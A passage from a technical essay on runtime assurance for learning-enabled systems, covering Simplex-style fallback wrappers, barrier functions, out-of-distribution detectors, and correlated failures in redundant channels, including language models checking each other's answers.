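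Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing commands, a simulator works out where each would have led, and the training algorithm penalises the unrecoverable ones. The rover's fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles, which provided about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without its wrapper from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these updates. But 8 failures in 1,000 is still far too many to run the network without the wrapper. The obstacles were also in the same places throughout.

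Retraining the network while it is in service also breaks the third premise, because the weights are no longer frozen. The induction proof still holds because it does not depend on the network. But if the proof's assumptions fail, the only remaining protection is the network behaving safely, and nobody has tested its latest version.

### Working with an unverified fallback

Proving that a fallback controller works can be as hard as proving the same of the main one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the problem by checking each of the fallback's plans as the machine runs. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical equipment.)

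The wrapper always stores one plan that it has found to be safe for all future time. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes a command, and the fallback builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe. If the new plan passes the wrapper's check in time, it replaces the stored plan; otherwise, the wrapper keeps the old one. The wrapper then executes the next command in the stored plan. If the first plan is safe, then by induction the machine always has a safe plan to follow, however badly both controllers perform. Engineers therefore have to trust only the checker and its model of the plant.

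A checker that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a theorem about performance. They show that the learned controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real components will only approximate these conditions, so some unnecessary interventions are likely.

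The design was tested on simulated F-16s spaced around a circle and flying towards its centre at 807 feet per second. The main controller sent every aircraft straight across the circle. The fallback used neural networks that compress a much larger set of collision-avoidance rules designed for two aircraft at a time. The required separation was 1,500 feet, and a horizontal distance below 500 feet counts as a near collision. The closest distances were as follows:

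| Aircraft | Collision-avoidance networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the smaller distance is the better result because both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly almost straight. The 15 aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

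These are strong results for a combination of two unreliable controllers, but they depend on a perfect model, because the checker predicted the flights with the same equations that the simulator used to fly them. At 807 feet per second, an aircraft covers the spare half foot in under a millisecond. The system also controlled all 15 aircraft, so none of them did anything unexpected. Checking could be too slow as well. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor would need about 16 seconds to check a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, while the controllers chose a new course every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe during the check, but the main controller would often be waiting for the result.

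### Correcting single commands

A barrier function lets the wrapper adjust a command by the smallest amount that keeps the plant safe, instead of handing over to a different controller. For the braking car, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance:

h = gap − v²/12

The car is in the recoverable region as long as h is not negative. The wrapper allows h to shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, so that dh/dt ≥ −αh for some positive number α. Working out dh/dt for an acceleration u turns this into a limit on the command:

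u ≤ 6αh/v − 6

If α is 0.5 per second and the speed is 20 m/s, a gap of 100 metres gives an acceleration limit of 4 m/s², which does not restrict the learned controller. The controller must brake at 2 m/s² or more at 60 metres, at 5 m/s² or more at 40 metres, and at the full 6 m/s² at 33.3 metres. If it proposes braking less than required, the wrapper substitutes the limit.

The intervention is smoother than a switch but starts much earlier. At 20 m/s, a car with this wrapper must start slowing once the gap falls below 73 metres, compared with a switching distance of 36.4 metres. Raising α to 2 reduces the 73 metres to 43 but makes the braking more abrupt. The method needs more calculation in each cycle than Simplex and gives the same guarantee, that the plant never leaves the region. Hobbs and colleagues note that with an explicit region, the method can work without a fallback controller,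 but they recommend having one in case the calculation finds no acceptable command. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own code on a group of small robots, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions without inspecting the code.

A shield does a similar job for systems with a limited number of states and actions. Engineers write the safety rules in formal logic, and software turns them into a monitor that corrects unsafe actions. Shields can also operate during training, but a network may then fail to learn from its mistakes. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum in two ways. In the first, the training algorithm replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and learned only from the replacement. In the second, it penalised the network's own action, then ended the run safely. When tested without protection, controllers trained the first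 way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, while those trained the second way did so in none. Developers who train a controller with a shield should therefore retest the controller before removing the shield.

### When the model of the plant is wrong

The car's fallback can brake at 6 m/s² only if the road has enough grip. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the fallback takes over at 20 m/s with a gap of 36.4 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 10.4 m/s (23 miles per hour), even though the wrapper and the fallback have worked as designed. If engineers always assume a wet road, the switching distance rises to 53.5 metres, and the fallback takes over from the learned controller earlier than necessary on dry roads.

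The fallback in an artificial pancreas, which supplies insulin to people with diabetes, can turn the pump off but cannot remove insulin the patient has already received. So the wrapper has to predict how far blood sugar will fall, using a model of the patient's body, which differs from person to person. In simulations by Phan and colleagues, a deliberately under-trained controller led to an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, and in none after retraining. Those tests assumed that the wrapper's model of the patient was right.

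Engineers can allow for measurement errors and disturbances by using reachability analysis, which calculates a set containing every state the plant could reach if those errors and disturbances stay within stated limits. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues use it as the switching rule for one-tenth-scale racing cars in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). A safety controller takes over if the area a car could reach under the proposed command overlaps an obstacle or the predicted area of another car. The wrapper can run this check without information about how the main controller works.

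The guarantee holds only within the stated limits. Musau and colleagues assume that another car will keep its speed and direction during the short prediction period, so a driver who suddenly swerves breaks the assumption. The prediction must also extend far enough ahead. A full-size car at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in one second but needs 33 metres to stop, so a one-second prediction would reveal the danger too late unless the wrapper also checked the braking that follows.

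Allowing for more error also makes the wrapper more cautious. Mehmood and colleagues simulated seven robots, assuming errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity. Over a 3.6-second plan, the possible position error grows to about 0.46 for each robot, or 0.92 for a pair, while the required separation was 1.7. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds. In a separate run with 12 robots, which assumed perfect measurements, the closest approach was 1.724. With position errors of 0.1, the wrapper could not have guaranteed that a pass this close was safe.

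### When the wrapper receives false information

Perception errors can also invalidate the proof's guarantee. Suppose the network that steers the car also estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle for the wrapper. If it fails to recognise a stopped truck, it may output a command to drive on and also indicate that the road is empty. The wrapper then approves the command because its calculation, though correct, relies on the wrong distance.

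Giving the wrapper a separate, simpler sensor reduces this danger but requires other assumptions. The proof for the rover in Phan and colleagues assumes that the wrapper has access to the full state of the system. The rover has 32 distance sensors around its edge, and obstacles must not protrude more than a centimetre into the blind spots between them. The test obstacles were all at least half a metre wide. A table leg three centimetres wide could fit between two sensors' fields of view, where neither the rover's network nor its fallback would detect it.

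A fallback controller can cause an accident if it receives bad data. If the navigation system gave Auto GCAS the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its hardware and software, and does not act if it finds a failure in a system it depends on. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against adding such a system where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more targets.

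Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, protect the path between the sensors and the wrapper by dividing one computer into two isolated domains. One runs the neural networks under Linux, and the other handles the sensors, motors, safety monitor and fallback. A fault or attack in the networks' software therefore cannot alter the monitor's sensor readings, although a faulty sensor can still give the monitor wrong readings.

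Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced at the end of a rotating arm, and on a rover with a camera and a laser scanner. They report that the fallback contained the learned components' faults on both machines. For the pendulum, the monitor used a calculated region from which the fallback can return the rod to balance. The rover's surroundings were too varied for equations to cover every dangerous situation, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The switching proof covers the pendulum if the model of the pendulum is accurate. The rover's safety depends on whether the designers chose good limits, and its monitor did not check whether the network's inputs resembled the training data.

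## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The Simplex switching rule depends on the plant's physical state, not on whether the network's current input resembles its training data. The argument's fifth premise adds that check. It governs the term u·d in the accident bound, which is the probability that an unfamiliar input occurs and the detector misses it. If one session in 1,000 contains an unfamiliar input, the detector must catch 999 of every 1,000 such inputs to reduce this term to one in a million.

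### Three different warning signs

An unfamiliar input, a low-confidence output and a dangerous physical state often occur together, but each can also occur alone. Suppose a robot arm's camera captures a box with purple printing, but every box in the training data was plain brown. The input is unfamiliar, yet the network may still find the edges with high confidence and place the box correctly. If a scuffed label could belong to either of two common box types, the network splits its probability between them, even though the training data included many such labels and the arm is standing still. If the arm's brakes have worn down, the images look the same and the network's confidence stays high, but at full speed the arm can no longer stop before it hits the fence.

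*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists separate monitors for a network's inputs, its internal activity, its outputs and the state of the machine. In a demonstration at Collins Aerospace, a network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The engineers deliberately trained it only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. Other monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and intervened when the network steered badly. The check on whether the images resembled the training data only helped decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping. This division is sensible, but it requires a second way to measure whatever the network estimates, which a robot arm with one camera may not have.

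### The autoencoder check

The autoencoder check in the proposal for stateless AI services has four steps.

1. Engineers train the autoencoder on the same inputs as the main network. It might squeeze an image of 10,000 brightness values into 100 numbers and expand them again. Training adjusts the weights to make the rebuilt image x̂ as close as possible to the original x.
2. They run it on familiar images that they kept out of training, and record the rebuilding error r(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², the average squared difference over the n values.
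3. They choose a threshold t, for example the error that only one familiar image in a thousand exceeds.
4. In service, the wrapper computes r(x) for each new image. If r(x) is greater than t, the image never reaches the main network and the fallback controller takes over.

The check works because the autoencoder compresses each image to 100 numbers, which can capture only the kinds of variation common in training. An image that varies in other ways loses detail.

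Averaging the reconstruction error over the whole image hides small objects. A hand that covers 20 by 20 pixels fills 0.04% of a one-megapixel image. Even if the error there is 100 times the normal level, the average rises by only 4%, which is probably within the ordinary variation between images. Engineers can compute the error separately for each small patch, but then every image gives thousands of chances for a false alarm. Some unfamiliar images are also easy to rebuild. If somebody covers the lens, the autoencoder may reproduce the flat grey image almost perfectly.

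### Distances, ensembles and conformal prediction

Other detectors use the main network itself. Just before its final answer, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features, written e(x). The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the features of each training class:

D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. Dividing by Σ makes a difference count for more in a feature that varies little. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 10, a difference of 5 counts as a distance of 5 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

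An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. On familiar inputs they should mostly agree, and on unfamiliar ones they may not. Let p be one network's probabilities for the possible answers, and let H measure how spread out a set of probabilities is (its entropy). Then

H(average of p) = average of H(p) + disagreement

Suppose two networks must classify a box in an image as light or heavy. If both give 50% to each answer, the total uncertainty is one bit and the disagreement is zero, so the image is probably just ambiguous. If one gives 90% to light and the other gives 90% to heavy, the total is still one bit, but about 0.53 bits of it is disagreement, which suggests that the networks lack relevant training.

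Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a decision with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. (Its more common use is to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.) Engineers compute the scores of n familiar inputs that they did not use in training. For a new input with score a, where a higher score means less familiar, they calculate

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least a) / (n + 1)

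and raise an alarm if p is no greater than the chosen rate α. With 9,999 stored scores and α = 0.1%, the alarm sounds when nine or fewer of them are at least as high as the new one. The false-alarm rate is then at most 0.1%, provided that the new familiar inputs and the stored ones come from the same source and their order carries no information. Successive images from one trip do not quite satisfy this.

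The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it and still miss 99.9% of unfamiliar inputs.

### Setting the threshold

A controller that takes ten inputs a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% hands control to the fallback unnecessarily 36 times an hour. These handovers add to h, the handover term in the accident bound. At that rate, a fallback that fails once in 10,000 handovers would fail about every 12 days of continuous operation.

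One remedy for false alarms is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, two in a row occur about once in 28 hours, and three in a row about once in three years. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues use a similar rule for returning control in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. The learned controller must propose safe commands for 25 periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds, before it drives the model car again.

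Consecutive images are nearly identical, though, so false alarms usually come in runs. Suppose that after one false alarm the next image has a 90% chance of causing another. The 36 false alarms an hour then form about 3.6 runs, averaging ten alarms each, and 81% of the runs last at least three images. Waiting for three alarms in a row reduces unnecessary handovers from 3.6 an hour to 2.9, a far smaller improvement than if the false alarms were independent.

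Waiting also delays the response to real problems. If the detector catches an unfamiliar object in each image with probability p, the average number of images before k alarms in a row is

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p))

If a detector has a 90% chance of flagging an unfamiliar object in each image, independently of the other images, a rule that requires three alarms in a row takes 3.7 images on average to trigger. At a 50% chance, it takes 14 images, or 1.4 seconds at ten images per second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 28 metres. A rule that requires only one alarm would take two images on average at the same 50% chance. These averages assume that misses are independent, but if the detector misses an object in one image because of its appearance, it will probably miss it in the following images too and may never raise the required alarms.

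Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive instead of less frequent. Cofer's aircraft could slow down before it halted, which gave the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. Engineers can also set a lower threshold at which the system logs an input without handing over control. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends counting anomalies and near misses as early evidence of new ways to fail.

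Choosing the threshold is also hard because nobody has examples of the inputs it is supposed to catch. Most published tests avoid the problem by averaging over all possible thresholds. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) compared thresholds tuned with and without examples of the threat. They first tuned thresholds using a standard measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, but in 116 of 864 runs the resulting threshold was so strict that the monitor rejected every image. They blamed the unequal numbers of right and wrong answers in the tuning data, then tried rebalancing the data and using a different measure. They also point out that developers who had examples of a threat in advance would normally add them to the training data.

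### Foreign images that looked more likely

A generative model seems to offer a more principled detector. It learns how probable each possible image is, so the wrapper could reject the improbable ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea by training a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showing it photographs of house numbers.

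The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model rates an image as more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model favoured the unfamiliar house numbers by about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, but a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers. The effect also appeared in two other kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, which are closely related to the network in the stateless-services proposal.

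Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why better generative models need not help. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. If familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve of the same width around 2, the best detector just flags high values. A perfect model of the familiar data also flags very low values, which are almost never unfamiliar in this example, and so it does worse than a badly wrong model centred far below zero.

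### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether more training data would eventually solve the problem. They called detection learnable if some method's error rate approaches the best possible as familiar examples accumulate, whatever unfamiliar inputs from a stated range arrive later. They proved that in several settings no method can do this.

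Detection is not learnable where familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, because the best decision about an input there depends on how common the unfamiliar ones are, and the training data contain no information about that. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) shows that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images technically meet this condition, but a one-megapixel colour image can take 2 to the power of 24 million forms. The paper also shows that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training data in both subject and style. It advises against expecting any single method to work everywhere.

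Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result and found exceptions. Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap and the learner can use any rule and unlimited examples. One exception is when every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples accumulate.

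The number of examples can be very large. Dividing a space of ten features, each between 0 and 1, into cells of side 0.1 gives 10¹⁰ cells, and an image has far more than ten features. However, real images occupy only a small part of the space. These theorems also concern the worst case, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data are easier to handle. An engineer who relies on this still has to show that the gap exists for the particular machine, including for objects that nobody has thought of.

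### What recent tests found

Li and colleagues tested detectors that use a classifier's features or its confidence, and argue that both measure the wrong thing. A network learns only the distinctions that help with its task. They trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis score, a feature-based detector, ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random training-class image only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

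Detectors based on the network's confidence did little better. Across 14 image networks, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, and the confidence-based detectors still missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Accepting 95% is standard for such comparisons, but in a controller that takes ten inputs a second, rejecting the other 5% would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. The networks also had low confidence on familiar images containing several objects, because more than one answer was correct.

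They repeated the test on a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors missed more than 95% of the unfamiliar examples in one new collection of sentence pairs and more than 92% in another. Rejecting one input in 20 at random would have missed 95%.

The usual improvements helped only in places:

| Remedy | What Li and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Measuring uncertainty about the network's own weights, as ensembles do | It became less useful as familiar training data increased, because the uncertainty shrank |
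| Training the network to be unsure about a set of foreign images | It improved most detection tests, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images |
| Adding an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples, it caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice |
| Larger networks and more data | Detection generally improved, but even a model trained on internet-scale data left an error of over 5% that no method using its features could remove |

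An engineer need not go as far as Li and colleagues, who call the whole approach misspecified. A detector that catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs still reduces u·d by 40%, and Dietterich credits recent vision models with major improvements in finding anomalies. But he also says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. The measured miss rates are far above the one in a thousand required in the example at the start of this section, and the tests used ordinary photographs and sentences, not the road scenes or factory images that a real controller would receive.

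### Catching only the inputs that cause errors

One reply is that a detector need not recognise everything unfamiliar, as long as it catches the inputs that cause harmful errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that detectors should be judged by the errors they catch. As they brightened a set of test photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Each of the network's answers can be marked right or wrong, even though any cutoff for calling the photographs unfamiliar is arbitrary.

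They also simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using the known source of each image. In 18 tests with new kinds of object, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. In tests with altered images, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers. These misses are consistent with the fifth premise, because the accident bound already allows for errors on familiar inputs in the term q·s. But they show that the wrapper needs other checks even if the premise holds perfectly.

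The reply is right about what engineers should measure, but it does not make detection much easier. Nobody has the correct answers in service, so the detector must still infer errors from signs such as strange features or low confidence. One of the simplest detectors flags features outside the range seen in training. Guérin and colleagues raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average by leaving out training images that the network had misclassified. About a third of its alarms were false, and that share would be higher in normal service, where errors should be much rarer than in the tests.

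Not every error does harm. For example, confusing two boxes of the same size and weight makes no difference to the pallet. Checks on physical state come closest to measuring harm, and they can work without testing whether an input is familiar. Musau and colleagues' model cars avoided obstacles that were absent from their learned controllers' training, but the wrapper had the layout of the track and the obstacles in advance. A wrapper that relies on a network to find obstacles still needs a way to detect unfamiliar ones.

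### Models trained on most public text

It is hard to define an unfamiliar input for a large language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that training on broad web data has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Almost any 20-word request has new wording but a familiar subject. The unfamiliar part may also lie outside the text. For example, an instruction to delete an old backup because a newer one exists is ordinary, but the agent may never have been trained for the case where the newer backup is empty.

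Engineers can make the question answerable by comparing an input with the model's job instead of with everything it has read. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe, and reports better detection for summarising and translation by using information from each token, the small pieces into which a model divides text. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes another method, which compares a general model with a copy that developers have trained further on texts from the job:

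score(x) = log p_job(x) − log p_general(x)

A low score means that the text is more typical of language in general than of the job. The general model provides a rough estimate of the missing term in Li and colleagues' ratio. The survey also distinguishes between inputs from a plainly different field and inputs that differ only subtly, such as two medical conditions that look alike. Inputs from a different field should be much easier to detect with this kind of score.

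Such a score detects requests outside the approved scope, which are not always the ones the model handles badly. It also requires the agent's job to be narrow enough that developers can collect typical texts for it. Dietterich notes that general-purpose AI has no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications. If an agent may receive any request, developers have no second body of text to train the copy on.

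## Independent checks and the failure rates that safety standards demand

If the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the wrapper may still catch the resulting error. Engineers can multiply the two safeguards' failure probabilities only if the safeguards fail independently. The argument's sixth premise is that they do, and experiments can rarely confirm it.

Suppose the robot arm has two channels, each a complete path from a sensor to the brakes, and either one can stop the arm. Each channel fails once in 10,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million demands. But suppose 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that defeats both, such as dust on a lens they share. If p is the failure rate of one channel and β is the shared fraction, the joint rate is about

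βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion, so the pair fails some 500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. In this model, which reliability engineers call the beta-factor model, a second channel can reduce failures by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here. A third channel behind the same lens reduces them very little further.

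Shared causes of failure also raise the accident bound. With q at one in a thousand and s at one in ten thousand, q·s was one in ten million. If 5% of the network's dangerous proposals have a cause that also defeats the wrapper, q·s rises to about one in 20,000.

To show that β is below 1%, testers need about 300 failures of one channel, none of them shared, by the 3/n rule. If that channel fails once in 10,000 demands, this takes about 3 million trials, and the result supports a joint failure rate no lower than about one in a million. Supporting a rate of one in 100 million directly would take 300 million trials, and redundancy was supposed to avoid testing on that scale. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates. They also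 find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of the assumption concerns N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily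 tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently, about 127 inputs would have made two or more fail, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyzes the data.

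Some pairs were much worse than this average. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, the chance of even one shared failure would have been about one in four. But version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, so a system with these two channels would have been no safer than version 8 alone.

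About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. More than one programmer forgot a case when computing the angle formed by three points on a straight line, which is 180 degrees if the point where it is measured lies between the other two and zero otherwise. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

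Knight and Leveson cautioned that their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. They took the result to mean that a voting system might be less reliable than theory predicted, not that voting was useless. Proponents of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some had misdescribed it.

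### Why careful separation is not enough

Two programs can fail together more often than independence would predict, even if their programmers share no mistake in the ordinary sense, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program fails on 1% of the hard demands and on none of the rest. Each program's overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the programs fail independently on any given hard demand, both fail on it with probability 0.01 × 0.01. Their joint failure rate over all demands is therefore one in a million, which is 100 times the product of their overall rates.

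In general, let θ_A and θ_B be the probabilities that channels A and B fail on a particular demand. As Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain, the joint failure rate is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. Engineers need it to calculate the joint failure rate, even if they know each channel's failure rate exactly. Having separate teams build the channels does not make the covariance zero, since the teams work on the same problem. Ideally, designers would choose channels with different weaknesses, so that demands that are hard for one are easy for the other.

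Littlewood and Rushby do not think this discredits diversity. The Airbus fleets have used diverse flight control software for a great many hours, apparently without a critical failure in the diverse parts. The evidence shows that diversity helps on average, but it does not give an assessor a number to use for a particular system.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding-agent systems. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. The models came from several developers, so the group was more varied than most companies would assemble for a real product.

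Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the developer or the language did not reliably reduce shared failures. Of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common error was in a test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues trace some other failures to ambiguous wording about angles, but this one is a mistake in geometry that a clearer specification might not prevent.

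Ron and colleagues also took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. This is somewhat weaker evidence for the method than they suggest, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Without that program, the average is about 173. Voting can suppress one bad program but cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

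### Using one model to check another

The proposal for stateless AI services relies on different base models checking each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured the differences among more than 350 such models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. This is a problem for designers, who would naturally pick two of the most accurate models.

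Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and the second approves the first's answer when it matches its own. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so about 0.33% of all answers are wrong but approved. Now suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong (an invented figure), and gives the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. Then 10% × 50% × 60% = 3% of all answers are wrong but approved. The check still catches 70% of the errors and may be well worth using, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected it to catch 97%.

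Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, though disagreement is still a good reason to stop and investigate. Knight and Leveson criticised an early proposal that relied on agreement, in which some engineers wanted to test critical software by running two programs on many inputs and treating every output on which they agreed as correct. Such a test can never find an error that both programs make in the same way, and those are the errors that make a redundant system fail.

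Training for independence has not solved the problem for smaller networks either. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes committees of up to five networks retrained with objectives that rewarded independence. The committees were still far less reliable than committees of independent networks would have been, and the paper concludes that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem.

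Designers probably gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding a second model. If a model prepares a payment, for example, a database lookup can confirm that the account exists and that the amount matches the invoice. These checks cover less than a second model would, but they share fewer causes of error with the first model.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby consider an extreme case of this idea. Their channel A is complex, and everyone accepts that it will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may contain no dangerous faults. They call B perfect if it never violates the critical safety property, however long it runs. Assessors cannot be certain that B is perfect, but they can assign a probability to it.

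Suppose that either channel can bring the machine to a safe state. The system then fails on a demand only if both channels fail. A perfect B cannot fail, so a system failure requires that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, so for given values of the two probabilities it carries no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply:

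P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is still the chance that A fails on a demand, but p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect. The proof already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation and there is no covariance to estimate.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, though, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into one term, C, and assume that if one exists the system always fails:

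P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 1,000 plausible for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B. With C at 1 in 100,000, the total, p_A × p_B + C, is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improve both channels to 1 in 10,000, the product p_A × p_B falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total falls only by about half because C stays the same. British assessors of nuclear plants use a similar floor, a recommended limit of 1 in 100,000 on claims about common-cause faults.

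The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which had two protection systems, either of which could shut the reactor down. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required only that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system was hard-wired and did much less, so a claim that it had no design faults was at least conceivable.

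For the robot arm, this approach gives a weaker bound that is easier to defend. If q is 1 in 1,000 and assessors put the chance that the wrapper has a dangerous fault at 1 in 100, the bound is the product, 1 in 100,000. Multiplying test results gave 1 in 10 million, but the weaker bound holds even if the network and the wrapper tend to fail in the same situations. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the reasoning to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

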